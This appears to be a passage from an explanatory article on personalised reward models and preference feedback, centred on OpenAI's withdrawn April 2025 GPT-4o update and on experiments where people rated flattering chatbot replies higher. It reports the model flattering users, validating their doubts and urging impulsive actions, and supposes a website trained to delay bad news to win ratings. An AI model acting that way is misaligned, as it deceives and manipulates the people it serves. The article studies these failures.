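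### What averaging loses

When designers pool comparisons from many people and A wins 75 out of 100, everyone may mildly prefer A, or three quarters of people may always want A and the rest never. The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead in both cases. Showing everyone A is reasonable in the first case but wrong for a quarter of people in the second.

Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid this, but most people give far too little feedback. The usual compromise is to learn a set of features from everyone's choices and only the weights from each person's own:

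$$r_u(x) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x) + w_{u,2}\,\phi_2(x) + \cdots$$

Here φ₁(x), φ₂(x) and so on are the features of page x, and the weights w measure how much user u cares about each one. Suppose page A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for type size, while page B scores 0.3 and 0.8.

| Weights for detail and type size | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| First student: 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Second student: 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
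| Average: 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

With the average weights, B wins by only 0.06, but an agent that always picks the highest score would show B to both students every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 review, warns of this effect, noting that optimisation can magnify biases that aggregation has built into a reward. With personal weights, each student gets the page that is better for them, and the system has to estimate only two numbers per student.

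Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with language models in *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They found that it helped more when there were more raters and when they disagreed more. The kind of disagreement also matters. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) starts from the view that a single aggregate is not enough when users disagree systematically. But if students differ only because they answer carelessly, personal weights will mostly fit the noise.

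*PREFER* (2026) used simulated users, whose true preferences were known, to test a system that summarises product reviews. The review content the system selected had a similarity to those preferences of 0.742 with personal profiles and 0.513 with uniform averaging, where 1 is a perfect match. Personalisation did better in 76.6% of 2,500 comparisons but did not help in the rest, even with simulated users.

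*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of weights with a written summary. One model learns to summarise a user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations, and a reward model trained alongside it uses the summary to score answers. The method improved reward-model accuracy by 11% to 77% over a standard Bradley–Terry model. These figures are presumably relative, so a 77% improvement on 50%, which is chance for a choice between two answers, would give 88.5%. The method also did 25% better than the best earlier personal reward model, and answers written using the summaries beat GPT-4o's default answers 72% of the time.

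How much feedback each person must give depends on what the system already has. Nam and colleagues' summaries can draw on past conversations as well as explicit choices, so they require no fixed number of comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that methods that learn personal weights over shared features need "a handful of preferences". The Valencia students averaged 253 choices each. Shared features could therefore save students a lot of work, but only if other people's choices have already revealed the features that matter to those students.

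A personal model also predicts more precisely what a given person will rate highly, whether or not it is good for that person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

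OpenAI trains its models with a weighted combination of reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that in some cases users' stored memories made the problem worse.

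A constructed example shows how testing changes separately can miss such an effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one under the old reward, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. After any single change, the honest answer still scores 0.12 higher, but after all three, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher.

The offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally gave good results, and a small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, so this one relied partly on the same kind of rating that training had begun to reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the model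 because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, early use and internal signals had made the problem clear. These signals included user feedback, which had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

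OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let some users try new models early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before the longer account, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Neither post reports how well these plans worked. The explanation is also OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. Neither post describes a test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

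An adaptive layout can't praise a student's foolish decision as ChatGPT can, but its reward could use ratings in the same way. People rated ChatGPT's answers at one moment, training favoured whatever they liked at that moment, and the live test then used similar ratings to judge the result. A course website trained this way might learn to delay telling students that a course is full, because they would rate the page before finding out.

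### Whether people prefer flattering answers

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether people generally rate flattery above more useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two controlled experiments that tested this. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone in a conflict described on an online forum, whose readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the second, 800 people each spent eight rounds discussing one of their own real conflicts with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

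| Effect of the flattering replies | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

So people gave higher ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise or put things right. For the real conflicts, they rated the quality of these replies 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. A reader might not notice such a small difference in a single rating, but an agent that maximises average ratings would favour the flattering replies.

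The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* adds an experiment with 801 people, again with imagined conflicts. Flattering replies increased people's belief that they were in the right by 43% and reduced their willingness to make repairs by 21%. Whether people thought the reply came from a person or from software made no significant difference to either result. Labelling advice as machine-written is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

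In the live chats, the comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have marked down harsh replies rather than rewarded flattering ones, and a third group given balanced replies would have helped to separate the two effects. It is also uncertain whether flattery served everyone worse. The imagined conflicts came with an independent verdict, but the real ones were ambiguous, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships later suffered.

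### When feedback is informative

Feedback given after use should be more informative than feedback given on sight, because a first impression can't include what people discover later. OpenAI argues for this in its criticism of short-term ratings but doesn't test it. Some experience of a system isn't always enough, however. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants rated the chatbot after eight rounds of conversation and still preferred the flattering version, but they hadn't yet lived with the consequences of its advice. Similarly, a student who rates a course website just after enrolling doesn't yet know what the course is like. Researchers could test whether later feedback is more informative by having some students rank pages on sight and others after a week of use, then checking which rankings better predict a new group's satisfaction a month later.

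People also have to be able to judge the outcome they are asked about. An experiment with the delivery game supports this. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people each route's partial return or regret, their choices followed those figures more closely, and the learned rewards produced near-optimal driving more often. Outside the game, the support is mostly argument. Knox and colleagues expect people to be worse at recognising good decisions in areas where they have less expertise. A student can judge whether the type is readable, but not whether the site has left out a more suitable course. Williams and colleagues' simulated users had the same difficulty when they rated a chatbot without being able to see that their booking had failed.

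The evidence for collecting feedback repeatedly is indirect. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, new comparisons in each round largely corrected the reward model, and Facebook's year-long notification test showed that people's early response to a change can reverse. Neither study trained an adaptive interface on repeated ratings from real people, so the benefit of doing so has been argued for but not demonstrated.

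Collecting more ratings at the same moment wouldn't remove a bias. Suppose flattering answers are rated 0.46 points too high and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging 100 independent ratings reduces the random error to 0.15 points but doesn't reduce the 0.46-point bias. Later ratings can correct the bias only if people have learned something in the meantime, such as whether the course they chose was any good. A website that can collect 100 answers would therefore probably do better to ask 50 students at enrolment and again a month later than to ask 100 students only at enrolment.
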